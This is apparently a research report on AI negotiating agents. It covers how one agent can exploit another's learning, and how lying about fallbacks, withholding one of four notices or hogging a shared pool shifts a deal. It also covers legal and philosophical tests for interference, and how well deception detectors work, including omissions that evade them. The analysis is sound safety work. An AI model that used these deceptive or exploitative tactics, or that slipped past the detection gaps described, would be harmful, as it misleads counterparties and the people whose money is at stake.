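Chicken is the closest of these games to B's experience with A. Each player swerves or goes straight, and if both go straight they lose 5 each. Early in training the shaper nearly stopped swerving, and its opponent learned to swerve, much as B learns that holding out fails.

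These experiments used one small model, games with two choices, and no conversation. They also required an opponent that retrained on its interactions with the same shaper. If B's firm never updated B's parameters and cleared B's memory after each deal, A could not shape B this way.

### Agents that adapt without retraining

Language models can also adapt to what is in their context without any change to their parameters. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied whether this makes agents exploitable. Its agents were small recurrent networks, not chat models, and played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas in which the reward was 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection.

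The researchers first trained an agent against many different fixed strategies, without telling it which one it was facing. It learned to identify its opponent's strategy during the game and respond well to it. They then froze the agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the first by exploiting its tendency to adapt. With one training method, the new agent averaged about 1.25 points per round, which implies that the first agent averaged at most 0.5. An agent that adapts during an encounter can therefore be exploited even if its parameters never change.

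It is less clear that today's language models adapt enough to be worth shaping. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiate the same kind of sale 20 times in a row, with the earlier transcripts available. For most combinations of instructions, the results in the last five negotiations were about the same as in the first five.

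Liu and colleagues then added a learning procedure in which a second model imitates the opponent's average behaviour in past negotiations. The agent drafts several possible moves, simulates how the negotiation would continue after each, and picks the most profitable one. Agents with this addition improved substantially over repeated negotiations.

The addition may also make them easier to exploit. The procedure's idealised mathematical form is equivalent to Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, an algorithm that Deng and colleagues list among the mean-based learners. Liu and colleagues write that its random element keeps opponents from exploiting it, but their guarantee concerns ordinary regret, which is not enough to prevent exploitation in the three-column game. The version for language models only approximates the algorithm, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Still, a negotiator that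 responds to its opponent's long-run average gives a patient opponent a reason to behave well for a while.

Other agents learn by rewriting notes. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (2026) describes language model agents that revise a readable statement of their strategy as their opponents change. B's notes might include the line "holding out for 50 does not work". B's firm could read that line and disagree with it, which is much harder when the lesson is stored across billions of parameters.

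An ordinary language model may also be poor at shaping. The negotiators that Cosentino and colleagues studied identified what the other side wanted but could not use this to gain an advantage over several turns. The successful shapers in these experiments were all trained to shape other agents.

### Shaping that benefits both sides

The last two rows of the ShapeLLM table show the technique benefiting both players. In a stag hunt, two hunters earn 4 each if both go after a stag, but a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing. Hunting hare is safer but earns less. Nine out of ten pairs of ordinary learners settled on hare. With a shaper, the players consistently settled on stag, and both earned about three times as much.

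In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the researchers raised the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. The shaper then led its opponent into cooperation, and the opponent earned 2.86 instead of 1. This shows that an agent with an extra reward for mutual cooperation can teach an opponent with ordinary incentives to cooperate. Without the bonus, the same shaper left its opponent with 0.10, so the result doesn't show that a selfish agent would teach cooperation.

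Selfish agents can still learn to cooperate if each can shape the other. When Weis and colleagues trained two of their extorting agents against each other, each one's attempts at extortion made the other more cooperative. Being open to extortion was part of what made this cooperation possible. With one of the two training methods, some pairs later fell back into mutual defection. Agents also ended up defecting if they had trained without a variety of opponents, or if the researchers told them whom they were facing.

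Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, pursued the same aim with language models. They used the prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items, one of which included messages. Ordinary training for individual reward made the models greedy in all three games, and they could then exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running with little reasoning.

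Piche and colleagues then used a shaping method called Advantage Alignment. During training, it reinforces actions that help the opponent if the agent has recently been doing well, and discourages them if it has been doing badly. The resulting agents cooperated with cooperative opponents and punished greedy ones. When a greedy learner trained against a frozen copy of such an agent, it failed to exploit the agent and learned to cooperate instead. Training requires access to the other agents' rewards, which is a practical obstacle because competing firms would have to share them, although the finished agent does not need them.

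A learner may gain from being open to manipulation. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, cite work on contracts in which both sides do better when the learner uses a manipulable algorithm. They also prove that no-swap-regret algorithms are "Pareto-optimal", meaning that no other algorithm does at least as well against every possible opponent and clearly better against some. Exponential weights is not Pareto-optimal in some games. But infinitely many other algorithms are, so a learner with a good idea of what its opponent wants may reasonably choose one that offers less protection.

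### The Stackelberg value as a test of exploitation

Hartline calls a learning algorithm manipulable if, in some game, an opponent can keep earning more than its Stackelberg value by a margin that does not vanish. This definition may not work as a test of conduct, under which A would be exploiting B's learning whenever A earns more than its Stackelberg value.

This test is attractive because it separates the effect of B's learning from the strength of A's position. If A could have earned as much by announcing its strategy to a perfectly rational B, A has not profited from any flaw in how B learns. If A earns more than that, B must have responded worse than it could have. The shaper in the prisoner's dilemma earned 3.96, well above the limit set by its single-round Stackelberg value of 1.

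But the test does not flag the running example. A's Stackelberg value in the weekly negotiations is about 80, so A could teach B to accept 40, or even 21, without exceeding it. The abuse of trust also stays within the limit, as does the shaper in chicken, where a player that commits to going straight earns 3. People who object to these outcomes object to A's bargaining power or its dishonesty, which the Stackelberg value does not measure.

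An agent can also fail the test while helping the other side. In the prisoner's dilemma with a bonus, the shaper's single-round Stackelberg value is again 1, because its opponent's best response in a single round is always to defect. The shaper earned 5.88, so it fails the test, even though it nearly tripled its opponent's earnings.

One remedy is to calculate the value for the whole repeated game, in which a player can commit to a strategy that responds to past moves. A shaper with the bonus could then commit to tit-for-tat and earn close to 6, so 5.88 would no longer be suspicious. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a rational opponent would insist on at least the 1 per round it can get by always defecting, which limits the shaper to 3.67, still below its 3.96. This gives sensible answers in both cases, but it would be far harder to calculate for a negotiation in ordinary language.

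Even a gain above the correct value need not come at B's expense. In the three-column game, B earned zero over the 1,000 rounds, the same as if A had openly committed to playing each row half the time and B had responded with Right. A gained 900 without leaving B worse off than under that commitment, although B missed the 450 it would have earned by playing Mid. Hartline describes a starker example, in which a learner whose average regret is only 0.01 can give its opponent a full point per round.

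A better test would add a second condition, that the learner ends up with less than it could have secured. The opponent in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma meets this condition, because it earned 0.10 when it could have secured 1. The opponents in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma with a bonus do not. But checking either condition requires knowing the payoffs, and Collina and colleagues note that sellers on a platform may not know how its owner makes money. In a negotiation, each side has good reason to keep its payoffs private.

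One could also argue that B should protect itself, because its firm chose how B learns and algorithms without swap regret have existed since the 1990s. This is a fair point about a company that prices goods by a standard algorithm in a simple market. It is weaker for language models, whose ordinary training doesn't guarantee that they avoid swap regret, and for negotiators with private information, who need a stronger guarantee that takes a lot of computation.

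More importantly, low swap regret would not prevent the 60/40 split. If A never offers more than 40, a B with no swap regret also learns to accept 40. Only a commitment of its own would help B, such as an instruction from its firm never to take less than 50. But Liu and colleagues prove that no single fixed policy is best against every opponent. This one fails badly if A refuses to raise its offer, because both firms then make 20 every week.

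## Whether these tactics should count as interference

B gets 40 of the 100 units instead of 50 if A lies about its fallback, forwards only three of the operator's four notices, or fills the pool with throwaway jobs. In the weekly negotiations, B also ends up with 40 once A's refusals have taught it to stop asking for more. The same happens if A breaks into B's server and alters B's record of A's fallback. The non-interference rule forbids only the break-in, although B's firm loses the same 10 units in every case.

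### The argument for a wide rule

The argument for extending the rule to all of these acts has three premises:

1. The rule exists to protect each agent's position in the negotiation.
2. Gray-zone tactics can damage that position as much as forbidden acts do.
3. A rule should treat all acts that deliberately do equal damage alike.

"Position" in the first premise could mean B's fallback or B's share of the deal. If it means the fallback, the premise supports a ban on filling the pool but not on lying about A's alternatives, because the lie leaves B's fallback at 20. If it means the share, the premise covers every tactic but also anything else that moves the price.

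The second premise holds for a loss of 10 but not for the worst case. If B knows its own fallback, it can walk away from any deal worth less than 20, so a lie about A's alternatives can't push it below 20. The three notices can, because B might settle for 5 if it wrongly thinks it would make nothing alone. A full pool can too, because B really would make nothing alone. The loss from a break-in has no limit, since A could go on to empty the firm's accounts. This is a reason to treat break-ins more strictly, but not to ignore the other tactics.

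The third premise fails. Suppose C, an agent for a third firm, honestly offers A's firm a joint order that would pay it 40, and A tells B about the offer. A's fallback is now 40, so A gets 60 and B loses 10. B lost the same amount when A made this claim falsely. But hardly anyone would want a rule against C's offer, because it would protect B from competition at the expense of A's firm.

A defender of the premise could reply that C did not harm B deliberately, because C wanted the business and would have made the offer even if B's share had been certain to fall anyway. But suppose A has no interest in working with C and asks for the offer only to use it against B. A then causes B's loss deliberately, yet A has only improved its alternatives before negotiating, as negotiation courses recommend. The difference between the false claim and the true one must therefore lie in the means A used,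 so a wide rule needs a test for which means are unacceptable.

### Five tests

Each of these tests has some precedent in philosophy or law, but the choice of tests and the verdicts in the table are this report's own. Several of the verdicts are open to dispute.

- **Absence:** is B worse off than if the agent responsible had not been there?
- **Intention:** did that agent act in order to make B concede?
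- **Disclosure:** would the tactic stop working if B knew about it?
- **Agreement:** would both firms have accepted a rule against it before they knew whose agent would be able to use it?
- **Bypass:** did the influence get around B's judgement instead of working through it?

A "yes" counts towards treating the act as interference. The last two rows are controls, an act the rule clearly should forbid and one it clearly should allow.

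| Act | Absence | Intention | Disclosure | Agreement | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A falsely claims a fallback of 40 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A forwards three of four notices | No | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
| A opens by demanding 90 | No | Yes | Perhaps | Probably not | Yes |
| A fills the pool with useless jobs | Only if the talks fail | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A refuses to offer more than 40 until B gives in | No | Yes | No | Probably not | No |
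| Control: A edits B's records | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Control: C makes A an honest offer worth 40 | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The absence test gets both controls wrong. Even after the break-in, B is 20 better off than if A had never existed. Without C, B would have got 50, so by this test C's honest offer is the only act that clearly leaves B worse off. The test measures how much B depends on another agent rather than how that agent behaves.

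The intention test classifies both controls correctly, but A also fails it by asking C for an offer purely as leverage. When two agents divide a fixed 100, trying to gain a unit means trying to take it from the other agent, so nearly all hard bargaining fails the test. The test is more useful for judging uses of the pool, where A may have a reason to run its jobs that is unrelated to B.

Asking whether a tactic would still work if disclosed separates deceit from the other tactics. If B learns A's true fallback or finds the fourth notice, it holds out for 50 again. But if the pool is full, B can't run its jobs even if it knows why. A also does better by announcing that it will never offer more than 40 than by letting B find out, because the announcement may save weeks without a deal. The result for the demand for 90 is uncertain, because a language model may recognise an anchor and still follow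 it. A break-in that disables B's software works even if B knows about it, so a rule based on disclosure alone would permit some of the worst acts.

On the agreement test, a firm that is equally likely to get 60 or 40 averages 50, the same as an even split. If it cares only about the average, it has reason to object to waste but not to the transfer itself. If filling the pool costs 6, the firm doing it gets 54 and the other gets 40, an average of 47. If both agents falsely claim fallbacks of 60, they make no deal and each firm gets 20. Both firms would therefore gain from banning false claims and throwaway jobs. They would probably not ban refusals, even though every week without a deal costs them 60 between them, because an agent that can't refuse can't turn down a bad offer. A practical weakness of the test is that a firm that already knows its agent is the better liar won't sign.

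The bypass test covers the break-in and the anchor. B reads the lie as an ordinary message and reasons correctly from it, so Critch's infiltration measure is zero. One could argue that false information itself bypasses someone's judgement, in which case the lie and the notices would count, but the filled pool still would not.

Refusing to offer more than 40 comes close to passing every test, even though philosophers sometimes count conditioning as manipulation. In *Manipulative Actions*, Robert Noggle retells a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students paid attention only when he stepped towards the door. They soon had him lecturing from the hallway. The trick would probably have failed if Skinner had known about it. B, however, may have correctly learned that A won't move. The switching strategies that exploit mean-based learners are closer to the Skinner case, because they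 work only while the learner expects past behavior to continue.

The tests differ most on the filled pool. Disclosure and bypass concern what B believes and how it reasons, so neither applies to a tactic that changes B's actual circumstances. Only intention and agreement cover both the pool and the lie, and intention also covers too many other acts. Agreement is therefore the best basis for deciding what to forbid. The other tests can help show why an act is objectionable or whether a particular agent has done it.

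### Wide and narrow accounts of freedom

Political philosophers similarly disagree about which hindrances take away a person's freedom. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, takes a wide view, on which one can hinder a choice by removing an option, replacing it with a worse version, or misrepresenting it. Filling the pool removes B's option of working alone. A threat to fill it if B refuses turns "refuse" into "refuse and lose the pool". The lie and the three notices misrepresent what B would get by holding out.

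*Liberdade como antipoder* (Pettit, 2010), the Portuguese version of an earlier article, defines interference as a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's situation of choice. This includes manipulation, such as controlling the agenda, shaping beliefs by deceit, or rigging the consequences of what someone does, but excludes accidental competition for scarce goods. In one example, someone deliberately occupies the only phone box to stop another person making a call, which is interference even though anyone has the right to use the box. This closely resembles filling the pool.

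Under the same definition, a trader who deliberately undercuts a rival to take its customers is also interfering, even where the market tolerates it. Pettit can accept this because his theory treats the term as morally neutral: interference may be innocent or even a duty, as when someone stops an attacker. A constraint layer, however, forbids all interference. A designer can therefore accept Pettit's definition and still reject a rule against everything it covers.

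The definition also depends on a baseline. Pettit describes a pharmacist who will sell an urgently needed medicine only on extortionate terms. This is interference because the patient is worse off than at the normal price. By analogy, A's refusal to offer more than 40 would be interference if an even split were the normal price for such deals. But two firms that have never worked together have no normal price.

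Pettit's main concern is power that nobody has used yet. On this view, someone whose doors are all open is still not free if a doorkeeper can shut them at will. If A's firm controls B's access to the pool, B's ability to refuse depends on A's goodwill, even if A never abuses its control. A designer who accepts this would give B its own account with the operator instead of just monitoring A.

Pettit also uses an objection from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin that applies to trained submission. If freedom meant only that nobody blocks what one wants, prisoners could free themselves by learning to like prison. Likewise, once B has learned to settle for 40, it no longer asks for 50, so an overseer that looked for rejected requests would find nothing wrong.

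On the narrowest accounts, other people make someone unfree to do something only by making it impossible. *Social Power and Negative Freedom* (Carter, 2013) gives the example of a neighbour's garden. A wall too high to climb makes a person unfree to enter, but a wall they could climb with enormous effort does not, and neither does a credible threat to kill anyone who enters. The argument for this odd-sounding result is that threats and offers both work by changing which option people prefer. A $10,000 reward for not parking in a space will usually deter more drivers than a $10 fine for parking there. If the fine takes away a driver's freedom to park, so does the reward, and few defenders of negative freedom would accept that conclusion.

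Even this narrow account counts filling the pool as interference, because it makes it impossible for B to run its jobs. The lie doesn't count, because it makes nothing impossible and B remains free to hold out for 50. The disclosure test gives the opposite answer on both tactics. Motives don't matter on this account, so A's ordinary work would also make B unfree if it left no room for B's jobs.

Carter does not conclude that a liar has no power over the person deceived. The article uses a classification by the political scientist Mario Stoppino, in which hidden manipulation can target someone's surroundings, unconscious psychological processes or factual knowledge. Secretly filling the pool would target the surroundings, using an anchor would target unconscious processes, and lying about a fallback would target factual knowledge.

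Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, explains that defenders of narrow accounts usually treat a threat as making a combination of actions impossible. A mugger's victim can keep the wallet or avoid being stabbed, but not both. By the same reasoning, A's threat to fill the pool removes B's freedom to refuse the deal and then work alone. Garnett argues that this still misses some cases of coercion and that freedom requires the absence of both prevention and coercion. A rule based on that view would cover more kinds of pressure than Carter's account does, but it would not obviously cover lies.

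According to *On the concept of political manipulation*, liberal thinkers since John Locke and John Stuart Mill have built their principles of non-interference mainly around force and coercion. An AI designer who borrows the term "non-interference" is likely to adopt the same focus and neglect tactics, such as deception, that use neither.

### How the law treats the same acts

Traders and lawyers usually don't know which side of the next dispute they will be on, so the rules they have long lived with are some evidence of what bargainers would agree to in advance, although the courts and legislatures that made them also had other aims.

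Contract law in English-speaking countries broadly distinguishes false statements from silence. Someone who signs a contract because of a false statement about an important fact can usually cancel the contract if it was reasonable to rely on the statement. Neither side has a general duty to volunteer information, but a half-truth, which is accurate but misleading because of what it omits, can count as a false statement.

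The classic American case on silence is *Laidlaw v. Organ*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1817. On the evening of 18 February 1815, Hector Organ was in New Orleans, bargaining over 111 hogsheads of tobacco with Francis Girault, a partner in the merchant firm Peter Laidlaw & Co. That night, three men brought word from the British fleet that Britain and the United States had signed a peace treaty. One of the men had a brother with a share in the tobacco venture, and the brother told Organ early the next morning. Organ called on Girault soon after sunrise, before Girault had heard the news. Girault asked whether there was any news that might raise the price. Organ apparently did not answer, and they closed the deal. A handbill made the news public at eight o'clock, the price of tobacco rose by 30 to 50 percent, and the two sides went to court over who owned the hogsheads.

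The sellers' lawyer argued that silence in reply to a direct question misleads as much as a false answer. Organ's lawyer replied that the buyer had merely got up earlier, that Girault could have insisted on an answer, and that two traders never know exactly the same things. Chief Justice John Marshall held that Organ had no duty to share the news, because such a duty would be hard to limit where both sides have equal access to information. But he added that each side must avoid saying or doing anything "tending to impose upon the other". The trial judge had instructed the jury to find for Organ, and the Supreme Court ordered a new trial so that a jury could decide whether Organ had imposed on Girault. The decision therefore protects silence less fully than its reputation suggests.

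If B hears about the shutdowns from another customer and A says nothing about the reserve system, A is in much the same position as Organ. Forwarding three notices out of four is harder to defend, because A has then done something that misleads B. The two also have unequal access to the facts, since the operator sends every notice to A.

A note in the report of the case translates the French jurist Robert Joseph Pothier's discussion of a problem from Cicero. A corn merchant reaches Rhodes during a shortage and knows that many more ships are close behind. In Pothier's version, corn sells for 100 livres a cask that day and will sell for 20 two days later. Pothier thought that a merchant who hid the news to get 100 would be acting unjustly, but that the courts should not undo the sale, because commerce would suffer if people could easily escape their contracts. However, he thought a buyer's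 outright misrepresentation could invalidate a contract.

Lawyers' professional rules prohibit some kinds of lie but not others. Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, the basis for most states' rules, forbids lawyers to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person. But the rule still permits "a degree of guile", as Hope Todd explains in an article for the D.C. Bar. An official comment exempts some statements that negotiators do not conventionally treat as facts, such as estimates of value and a client's intentions about an acceptable settlement.

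In 2006 the association's ethics committee applied the rule to negotiations in Formal Opinion 06-439. As quoted in The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must lawyers always tell the truth even when negotiating settlement agreements* (2024), the opinion ordinarily exempts statements about a party's goals or willingness to compromise, along with "puffing", the exaggeration customary in negotiation. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* gives examples of what is not allowed, such as misstating a cost figure or claiming to have evidence that does not exist. According to *Office of the General Counsel*, an article on professional ethics, a lawyer also may not settle a case while concealing that the client has died.

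If A were a lawyer, it would probably be allowed to say "we won't take less than 60" when it would really take 50. It would not be allowed to say "our accounts show that we make 40 alone" when they show 20. Either statement could get A 60 and leave B 10 worse off, so the lawyers' rule depends on what the other side can reasonably rely on, not on the size of the loss. A negotiator expects the other side to exaggerate its limit, but a figure from the accounts is a statement of fact that the negotiator can reasonably rely on.

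The Practising Law Institute's *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"* describes significant debate over whether lawyers may misstate the least a client would accept. *A Reminder About Ethics in Negotiations* criticizes the official comment for appealing to "generally accepted conventions" without identifying them or addressing whether both sides must share them. This problem is more serious for AI agents, since the uninformed negotiators that Miceli-Barone and colleagues studied tended to trust what they heard. Lawyers can also be liable under the law of fraud even if nobody disciplines them, according to *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials*, a set of training notes.

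Competition law is the nearest parallel to filling the pool. In 1966 the US Supreme Court distinguished a monopoly that a company deliberately acquires or maintains from one that grows out of a better product, business skill or luck. That is roughly the difference between A's throwaway jobs and C's better offer. In 1985 the Court upheld a verdict against a ski company that owned three of the four mountains in Aspen. The company had ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell that owner lift tickets even at full retail price. It gave up sales to hurt a smaller rival, much as A gives up money on useless jobs.

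Some American antitrust lawyers have proposed asking whether an act would have made economic sense if it had not excluded a rival. Throwaway jobs would fail this test, and so would the old backlog that costs A's firm 6 to run and is worth only 4, if someone could establish those figures. But American and European law on exclusion by a single company applies mainly to companies with substantial market power, and A may have no market power but still control the one pool that B depends on.

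None of these laws gives B itself any rights. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban protects persons and groups of persons, so it does not protect an AI agent that another agent tricks. It might protect the people behind that agent if the trick also distorted their own decisions. Similarly, in Pettit's theory only persons or groups of persons can be dominated, not a mere corporation. Any case for protecting B therefore rests on the people whose money it is spending.

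### The case for a narrow rule

A narrow rule against disabling, seizing or altering other agents is useful partly because everyone roughly understands it. Manipulation is much less clear. Cohen (2025) writes in *An Elusive Concept* that philosophers still lack a broad theory of what it is and when it is wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people usually distinguish it from both coercion and rational persuasion. This leaves open whether everything in between counts as manipulation.

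Human courts can work with vague standards because they can take months to hear both sides. A constraint layer may have to decide within seconds, and its decisions override every bargaining goal. Suppose it blocks the deal whenever it suspects a lie. If A was honest, B gets 20 instead of 50, a loss three times as large as it would suffer from an undetected lie. If A did lie, B gets 20 instead of the 40 it would have received from the unfair deal. Blocking therefore helps B only if it discourages A from lying in later negotiations.

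Vagueness is a good objection to a ban on "manipulation", but some rules wider than the present one are clear. "Do not state a figure that your own records contradict" and "do not use more than half of the pool without agreement" are both about as clear as "do not alter B's files". These wider rules leave gaps that a capable agent may find, but so does the present one.

Negotiators also have reason to keep some information secret. If A has to reveal that it would accept anything above 20, B can offer it 21. In the auctions run by Erdogan and colleagues, giving everyone exact figures destroyed gains for nearly every model. The legal scholar Anthony Kronman gave another reason for secrecy in 1978, arguing that people would invest less in acquiring information if they had to give it away before they could profit from it. Organ's case is a poor example of such investment, though, because a friend's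 brother supplied the news and the whole city could read it within hours.

A ban on lying doesn't require anyone to disclose anything. A can decline to discuss its fallback, and if it does so whatever its fallback is, B can infer little from the refusal. The secrecy argument is therefore much weaker against a rule on false statements than against compulsory disclosure.

The most troubling objection to a wide rule against these tactics is that agents could exploit it by making false accusations. Suppose an accusation of misusing the pool suspends A's access until someone has checked the records. A's fallback drops from 20 to zero while B's stays at 20, so B now gets 60. By accusing A falsely, B gains exactly as much as A could have gained by filling the pool.

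Leaving both sides' fallbacks unchanged during the check and penalising knowingly false accusations would help. But any pause in the talks hurts the less patient side, so a patient agent could still gain from making complaints. Clear rules, with records that both sides can inspect, would shorten the pause.

Defenders of a narrow rule can also point out that B has other protections, since its firm can sue for fraud, check B's profits or stop dealing with A. But most of these remedies require the firm to notice that something went wrong, and people with weaker agents in Anthropic's office marketplace generally did not seem to notice.

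### Hard rules for some tactics, graded costs for others

The best arguments on each side apply to different tactics, so a designer need not choose one rule for all of them. Hard rules suit acts that both firms would want to ban in advance and that a record can prove. These acts include break-ins, false statements of checkable fact (such as a figure from the accounts), use of the pool beyond an agreed share, and messages disguised as instructions from B's own firm.

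At the other end, A should remain free to keep quiet about its own limit, refuse an offer and look for a better one elsewhere. A stated limit such as "we won't take less than 60" is harder to judge. Lawyers mostly tolerate such statements, but that justifies allowing them between AI agents only if both sides know not to rely on them.

Extreme anchors, displays of anger, misleading emphasis and strategies that exploit a learner fall between the two. They are hard to define and often resemble ordinary bargaining, so a strict ban would block too many good deals. A designer could instead have A's system subtract a penalty from A's score, such as twice the estimated loss to B multiplied by the probability that A is using the tactic. If A would gain 10 and B would lose 10, a probability of 80 percent gives a penalty of 16, which exceeds A's gain. At 30 percent the penalty is only 6, so A goes ahead.

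Because the cost grows with the loss, it would still deter A if the firms were dividing 10,000 instead of 100, while a fixed penalty would not. But the estimate of the loss depends on how reliably a detector can recognise the tactic, and on B's fallback and what B would otherwise have accepted, which B has good reason to keep private. The approach also works only if A's own firm agrees to run a system that makes its agent less profitable, or if a marketplace requires every firm to do so.

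Strict rules against some tactics can also encourage agents to use others. If lying is forbidden but leaving out facts is only penalized, A has a reason to drop the false claim and forward three true notices instead. B would still lose 10, but A would have broken no hard rule. Starace and Soule suspected that safety training had pushed their models from falsehoods towards framing in this way.

A rule modelled on the law of half-truths would close part of that gap. A could stay silent about the pool, but if it sent B any of the operator's notices on a subject, it would have to send the rest too. A could still write a short summary or put the important notice last, so graded costs would still be needed to deal with misleading emphasis. But an incomplete set would be easy to prove, because the operator's log would show that A had received four notices and forwarded three.

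## Detecting misleading messages

A constraint layer can block false figures or penalise misleading emphasis only if it can detect them. Formal offers and messages are text, so any layer can read the ones its agent sends and receives. Its other access depends on who runs it. A layer inside agent A can also read A's private facts, such as its firm's accounts and the pool operator's notices, and perhaps the reasoning A writes before each message. A layer that B's firm runs has access only to the information on B's side. A marketplace could check the information on both sides if the firms allowed it.

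No layer can directly observe what B believes or why A chose its words. It has to infer both, because the behavioural definition of deception depends on them. A's written reasoning is useful evidence but may not reflect what produced the message. Reading a model's internals is not yet dependable either. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that internal features labelled as "deception" rarely activated while models lied, although unlabelled patterns separated compliant from non-compliant answers in a second setting.

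### Comparing statements with known facts

The simplest method extracts each factual claim from A's message, checks it against A's records and flags any contradiction. If A writes "our accounts show that we make 40 alone" and the accounts show 20, the layer can stop the message without estimating what B believes or what A intended.

When no record covers a claim, the layer can ask A how likely the claim is to be true. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) tested this on answers that models gave under pressure or conflicting incentives, without being told to say anything false. It measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random deceptive answer above a random honest one, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Treating low reported belief as a sign of deception scored between 0.72 and 0.88 for two open models on two benchmarks.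 Asking how firmly the model would defend its answer worked less well, because models often said they would defend claims that they rated as probably false.

Self-reports fail when training has changed what a model reports as true. Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a question contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. Two of these models gave their false answers an average probability of about 0.85.

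Neither check catches A when it forwards the three genuine shutdown notices and withholds the fourth, because every statement matches the records and A can honestly report that each is true. The gap is large if other systems resemble Starace and Soule's deceptive adviser, which used misdirection in 88.5 percent of its answers.

### Measuring what the listener comes to believe

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, propose looking at the listener instead. Their metric, belief misalignment, takes four steps:

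1. List the relevant facts, each either true or false.
2. Have a language model estimate which of them the listener believes before the conversation.
3. Repeat the estimate after the speaker's last message.
4. Subtract the listener's errors at the start from those at the end, and divide by the number of messages the speaker sent.

A positive result means the conversation moved the listener away from the truth. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 20 people to rate the deceptiveness of 60 dialogues. Belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.79 with their ratings, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements. The next-best measure, at 0.74, adds up all changes in the listener's beliefs, so a speaker who corrects a badly mistaken listener also scores as deceptive. With only 60 dialogues, the difference between 0.79 and 0.74 may be due to chance.

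The belief misalignment score depends heavily on which facts the layer tracks. Suppose it tracks two true facts about the pool: the operator has scheduled shutdowns, and B's jobs will run as usual. At first B doesn't know about the shutdowns and assumes that its jobs will run, so it has one error. After reading A's three notices, B knows about the shutdowns but thinks its jobs will fail, so it still has one error. Belief misalignment is therefore zero, although B has just lowered its fallback from 20 to zero. If the layer tracked only whether B's jobs will run, the score would be one new error over three messages, or 0.33.

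The metric is also zero when A does not correct an existing error. If B has already heard about the shutdowns from another source and A does not mention the reserve system, B is as wrong at the end as it was at the start.

One of the published examples has the same problem. A charity worker talks about a planned kitchen and avoids mentioning that the charity has not yet helped 100 children and lacks a committed team. A judge model found no deceptive message, but belief misalignment was 0.25, which Abdulhai and colleagues attribute to the omissions. Their estimates of the donor's beliefs do not support that explanation. The donor was already wrong about the children and the team before the worker's first message. The score rose because, according to the estimates, the donor came to believe falsely that administrative costs were high and stopped believing that a kitchen was planned. The conversation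 was mostly about the kitchen, so the second change looks like an error by the model that estimated the beliefs.

Listeners also infer one fact from another. Abdulhai and colleagues give the example of a buyer who hears that a house has many bathrooms and assumes it has many bedrooms. They left such linked facts out of their tests because human raters would have found them hard to judge, but the three notices rely on this kind of inference.

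### Training against the metric

A designer can also use belief misalignment to make an agent more honest. Abdulhai and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to play a seller who wants a buyer to visit a house. The model held whole conversations, and its reward depended on how little it had misled the buyer by the end of each one.

| Seller | Belief misalignment (rescaled) | Task reward |
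|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-tuned model | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Model trained to imitate a filtered set of dialogues | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Model trained over whole conversations | 0.11 | 0.40 |

Abdulhai and colleagues report the drop from 0.49 to 0.11 as a 77.6 percent reduction. They describe the loss of task reward as insignificant, but the seller lost about a quarter of its reward. Imitation achieved nearly two thirds of the reduction with almost no loss of reward. Telling a model to be honest was unreliable. One larger model's score fell from 0.48 to 0.33, but another's rose from 0.67 to 0.75.

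The 77.6 percent reduction is in a score based on how the conversation changed the accuracy of the buyer's beliefs, not in the number of lies the seller told. Before rescaling, scores in this task generally ran from −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling is linear, a conversation that left the buyer's beliefs as accurate as before would score about 0.67, so even the standard model, at 0.49, left buyers better informed on average. Training made the model considerably more informative. That result is useful, but the trained agent earns a quarter less reward, so a firm using it will want its competitors to train theirs the same way.

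### Scoring one fact at a time

*DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of which facts matter with a system of language models based on information manipulation theory, which the communication researcher Steven McCornack published in 1992. According to the theory, people deceive mostly by distorting how they present truthful information. DECOR splits the information the speaker was given into single facts and weights each from 1 to 3, where 3 means decisive. It then scores the speaker's treatment of each fact for four kinds of manipulation, from 0 (none) to 1 (severe).

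| Kind | What it covers | How A could do it with the reserve system |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Leaving a fact out or burying it | Keep back the fourth notice |
| Quality | Falsifying or distorting it | Write that the reserve can run only half of B's jobs |
| Relation | Changing the subject | Answer a question about the reserve with the shutdown dates |
| Manner | Making it unclear | Write that "contingency arrangements may apply" |

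DECOR averages the four scores for each fact, then takes a weighted average over all the facts. Suppose there are three facts: A's firm manages the account (weight 1), the operator has scheduled shutdowns (weight 2), and the reserve will run every job (weight 3). If A forwards the first three notices and does nothing else, the last fact scores 1 for quantity and 0 on the other three measures, an average of 0.25, and the other two facts score 0. The overall index is 3 × 0.25 ÷ 6 = 0.125, which is low for an omission that makes B lose 10.

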